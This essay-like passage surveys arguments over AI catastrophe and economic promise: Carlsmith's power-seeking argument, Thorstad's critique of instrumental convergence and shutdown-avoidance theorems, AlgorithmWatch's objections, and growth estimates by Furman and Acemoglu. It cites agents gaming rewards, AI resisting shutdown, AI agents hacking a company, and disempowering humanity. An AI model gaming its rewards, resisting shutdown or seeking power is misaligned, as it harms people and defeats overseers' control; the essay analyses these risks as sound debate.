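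The usual argument that AI would do something catastrophic concerns power. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, gave a well-known version in 2021, which runs roughly as follows. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build agents with the right goals than agents with the wrong goals that still look worth using.
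4. Some of the agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people.
5. They will end up disempowering humanity altogether.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Events since 2021 have made the first two steps look fairly plausible. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the next two in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that most of Field's experts had never heard of. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that go by that name.

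- **Goal realization:** power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore tend to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Carlsmith's argument needs the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad says this doesn't follow from the claim that power would help them achieve many of their goals, and he uses himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he likes to receive his salary, but he has no wish to rule the world. He wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

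One way to fill the gap is to argue that AI will have badly wrong goals. Training can go wrong. One simulated agent, rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly dry, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems. To threaten humanity, an AI would need to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed that harm. He thinks nobody has given good reason to expect errors of that size. When he asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

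This is the weakest part of his case. How a model answers a question about ethics is only modest evidence of how it will behave during a long task. An embezzler can explain why theft is wrong, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July could presumably have explained what was wrong with hacking. Still, examples of agents breaking into a company don't establish a tendency towards disempowering humanity, which is a far more extreme act.

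Others have tried to fill the gap with mathematics. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems to the effect that most goals are best served by keeping one's options open. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one permanent state, or enter a room where it can settle in any of nine others. If the ten states are given different values at random, the best state will be in the room 90% of the time, and the agent must avoid shutdown to reach it.

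Thorstad's best objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states and the room has nine, the best state will be in Dreamland

90 / (90 + 9) ≈ 91%

of the time. If counting states predicts behaviour, engineers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Perhaps a clever agent would notice that 90 ways of counting sheep are much alike, and ignore how many there are. But then the number of states shouldn't have told us much about shutdown in the first place.

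He also doubts that shuffling an agent's values can tell us anything about the agent that training produces. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but he is no more likely to become one. And a theorem about resisting shutdown does not show that an agent would pursue catastrophic goals, because an agent that resists being switched off need not want to take over.

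These objections are strong against the theorems, but they show only that the leading arguments fail to establish the claim, not that the risk is small. Thorstad also deals only with AI that seeks power, so someone who worries about terrorists using AI to design a virus could accept everything he says. But unlike most of the critiques discussed so far, his argument doesn't depend on what AI safety researchers believe or who funds them.

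### AlgorithmWatch's objections

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people, also argues mainly on the merits. Its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) accepts that AI poses long-term risks and that future people matter, but objects to how longtermists and effective altruists reason about both.

They accuse believers in AGI of *technological determinism*, meaning that people go from supposing AGI might arrive to planning as if it will, and stop discussing whether to build it. This describes some executives fairly, but it fits badly with one of the critics' own examples, Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, in which he demanded that governments shut the research down. He could hardly ask for that if he thought AGI was inevitable.

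Their next objection is *false precision*. The probability that a coin lands heads comes from repeated trials, whereas the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from asking people what they think. Loi and colleagues are right that multiplying such a guess by Bostrom's numbers of future lives makes it look like a measurement. But the future lives aren't essential. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive is

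0.01 × 8 billion = 80 million

expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance is 800,000. The uncertainty about the first number remains, and it matters a great deal whether 1% or 0.01% is closer. Refusing to give any number wouldn't remove that uncertainty, because governments would still have to decide how much to spend.

They also think that these calculations only seem neutral. Almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad, and deaths are easy to multiply, while dignity and rights are not, so the calculations leave out rights even though no one has argued against them. This is a good objection to a way of setting priorities, but a person could accept it completely and still think that AI might kill us all.

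Loi and colleagues propose a different route to disaster, in which human rights violations erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against threats to their existence. They call this route about as plausible as misaligned AI, but offer no estimate for either. They admit that empirical research would be needed to show whether longtermists neglect such routes.

They discuss whom longtermism suits only after presenting arguments against its reasoning. They argue that it concentrates on risks that don't threaten any company's profits in the near term. This helps explain why bad reasoning might be popular, and a reader who rejects the explanation can still accept the earlier arguments.

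### The economic promise

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates the boom's effect on the US economy so far by running the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the surge in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output. He concludes that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying stock market boom has also made people richer and readier to spend. Together they have raised GDP by about 0.6%.

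Furman measures how buying AI equipment affects an economy. The optimists' promise is about the effects of using it, which his model leaves out. He does think that AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He also warns that he has used just one model.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They find that AI has had small effects on productivity so far, and think the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI. They still consider it likely that AI will have large and lasting effects, because it resembles earlier technologies that did, in that it is spreading widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.

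Such technologies can take decades to pay off. American factories began using electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the big gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around them. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) cites this prediction while arguing that the AI boom isn't only for oligarchs, and notes that a productivity boom driven by information technology was already under way when Krugman wrote. Pessimists can take a warning from Krugman's prediction, and optimists from Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would do all human work by 1985.

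The evidence doesn't yet show the abundance that founders promise, or that the promise is a cover story. Who gets the money is a separate question. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Critics of oligarchy can cite that finding even if growth accelerates.

### An economist's case against explosive growth

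The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu challenged optimism about AI in roughly the way Thorstad challenges fear of it. In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), he estimated that AI would raise productivity by a total of about two-thirds of one per cent over ten years. His method multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI takes over by the average saving on that work. Drawing on other researchers' estimates, he assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, that firms would find it worthwhile to use it for 23% of those within the decade, and that using it would cut the cost of the tasks it took over by about 14%.

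Acemoglu took these numbers from studies of much weaker AI. Readers who think they are out of date can substitute others, which is a considerable strength of his argument. The right-hand column below contains deliberately generous guesses.

| | Acemoglu (2024) | Generous guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that firms hand over within ten years | 23% | 80% |
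| Saving on each task | 14.4% | 40% |
| Rise in productivity over ten years | 0.66% | 19% |
| Rise per year | 0.07% | 1.8% |

An extra 1.8% a year would be a large gain, and would mean Acemoglu's own forecast was far too low. It would still be far below explosive growth, which economists often take to mean 30% a year or more, enough to double the economy in under three years.

Believers in explosive growth answer that the method counts only savings on existing tasks. They care most about the possibility that AI will invent things, including better AI, and that those inventions could speed up the next ones. Economists such as Charles Jones reply that growth depends on whatever is hardest to speed up. Suppose that AI made 90% of the work in developing a drug instant but left the remaining 10%, mostly clinical trials, as slow as ever. Drug development would be ten times faster, and even a more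 capable AI couldn't improve on that without speeding up the remaining work. The two sides disagree about how many such bottlenecks there are and whether AI can eventually remove them. The proofs of November 2026 are little evidence on either question, because mathematics doesn't require steps like clinical trials.

### Who has to prove what

Thorstad writes that international concern about AI on this scale should rest on a "correspondingly strong argument". Carla Zoe Cremer has complained that critics of such concern face a stricter test than the people who voice it. In 2021 she and Luke Kemp published a critique of the academic study of existential risk, which argued that the field lacked a rigorous and safe method. By her account, the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. Some senior people tried to stop them from publishing it, largely because they feared offending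 funders. She said that reviewers contested even the case for democracy, which has plenty of research behind it. Yet the field, she said, had adopted ideas such as differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones) with hardly any research to support them.

This is one side's account, and she and Kemp had picked about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. Reviewers may also reasonably ask more of a paper that says a whole field's approach is wrong than of one that adds a detail. But that defence doesn't cover her example, since a plan for steering the world's technology is not a detail. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that he was sorry and would be excited to fund this kind of criticism. His offer was generous, but it left critics dependent on the people they were criticising.

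What she describes is also common. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent versions of a paper to 75 reviewers for a psychology journal. The versions had the same methods but different results, and the reviewers rated the methods more highly when the results agreed with their own views. A similar experiment with papers about AI risk would be better evidence than people's memories of painful reviews.

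Critics of industry optimism have met the same obstacle inside companies. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over the "stochastic parrots" paper, which warned about the costs and biases of large language models. Google said she had resigned and the paper ignored too much relevant research. Her colleague Nicolas Le Roux responded that Google had always checked his own papers for confidential material, never for the quality of their literature reviews. Andreessen published his manifesto on his own firm's blog, without having to satisfy a reviewer about its references.

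How strong an argument someone owes depends partly on what they are asking for. Suppose that a safety rule costs 1 unit and halves the chance of a disaster that would cost 1,000. If p is the chance of disaster without the rule, the rule is worth having when

0.5 × p × 1,000 > 1,

that is, when p is above 0.2%. A long pause that costs 200 units and has the same effect is worth it only when p is above 40%. Those who want the pause therefore have to show much more than those who want the rule, and Thorstad's objections hurt them more.

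By this calculation, people who oppose the rule also need a reason to think the chance of disaster is below 0.2%, and the lack of proof that catastrophe is likely isn't one. Andreessen would say that the rule does far more than 1 unit of harm, because delay means people die of diseases AI could have cured. That may be true, but he would then need to estimate the benefit of those cures.
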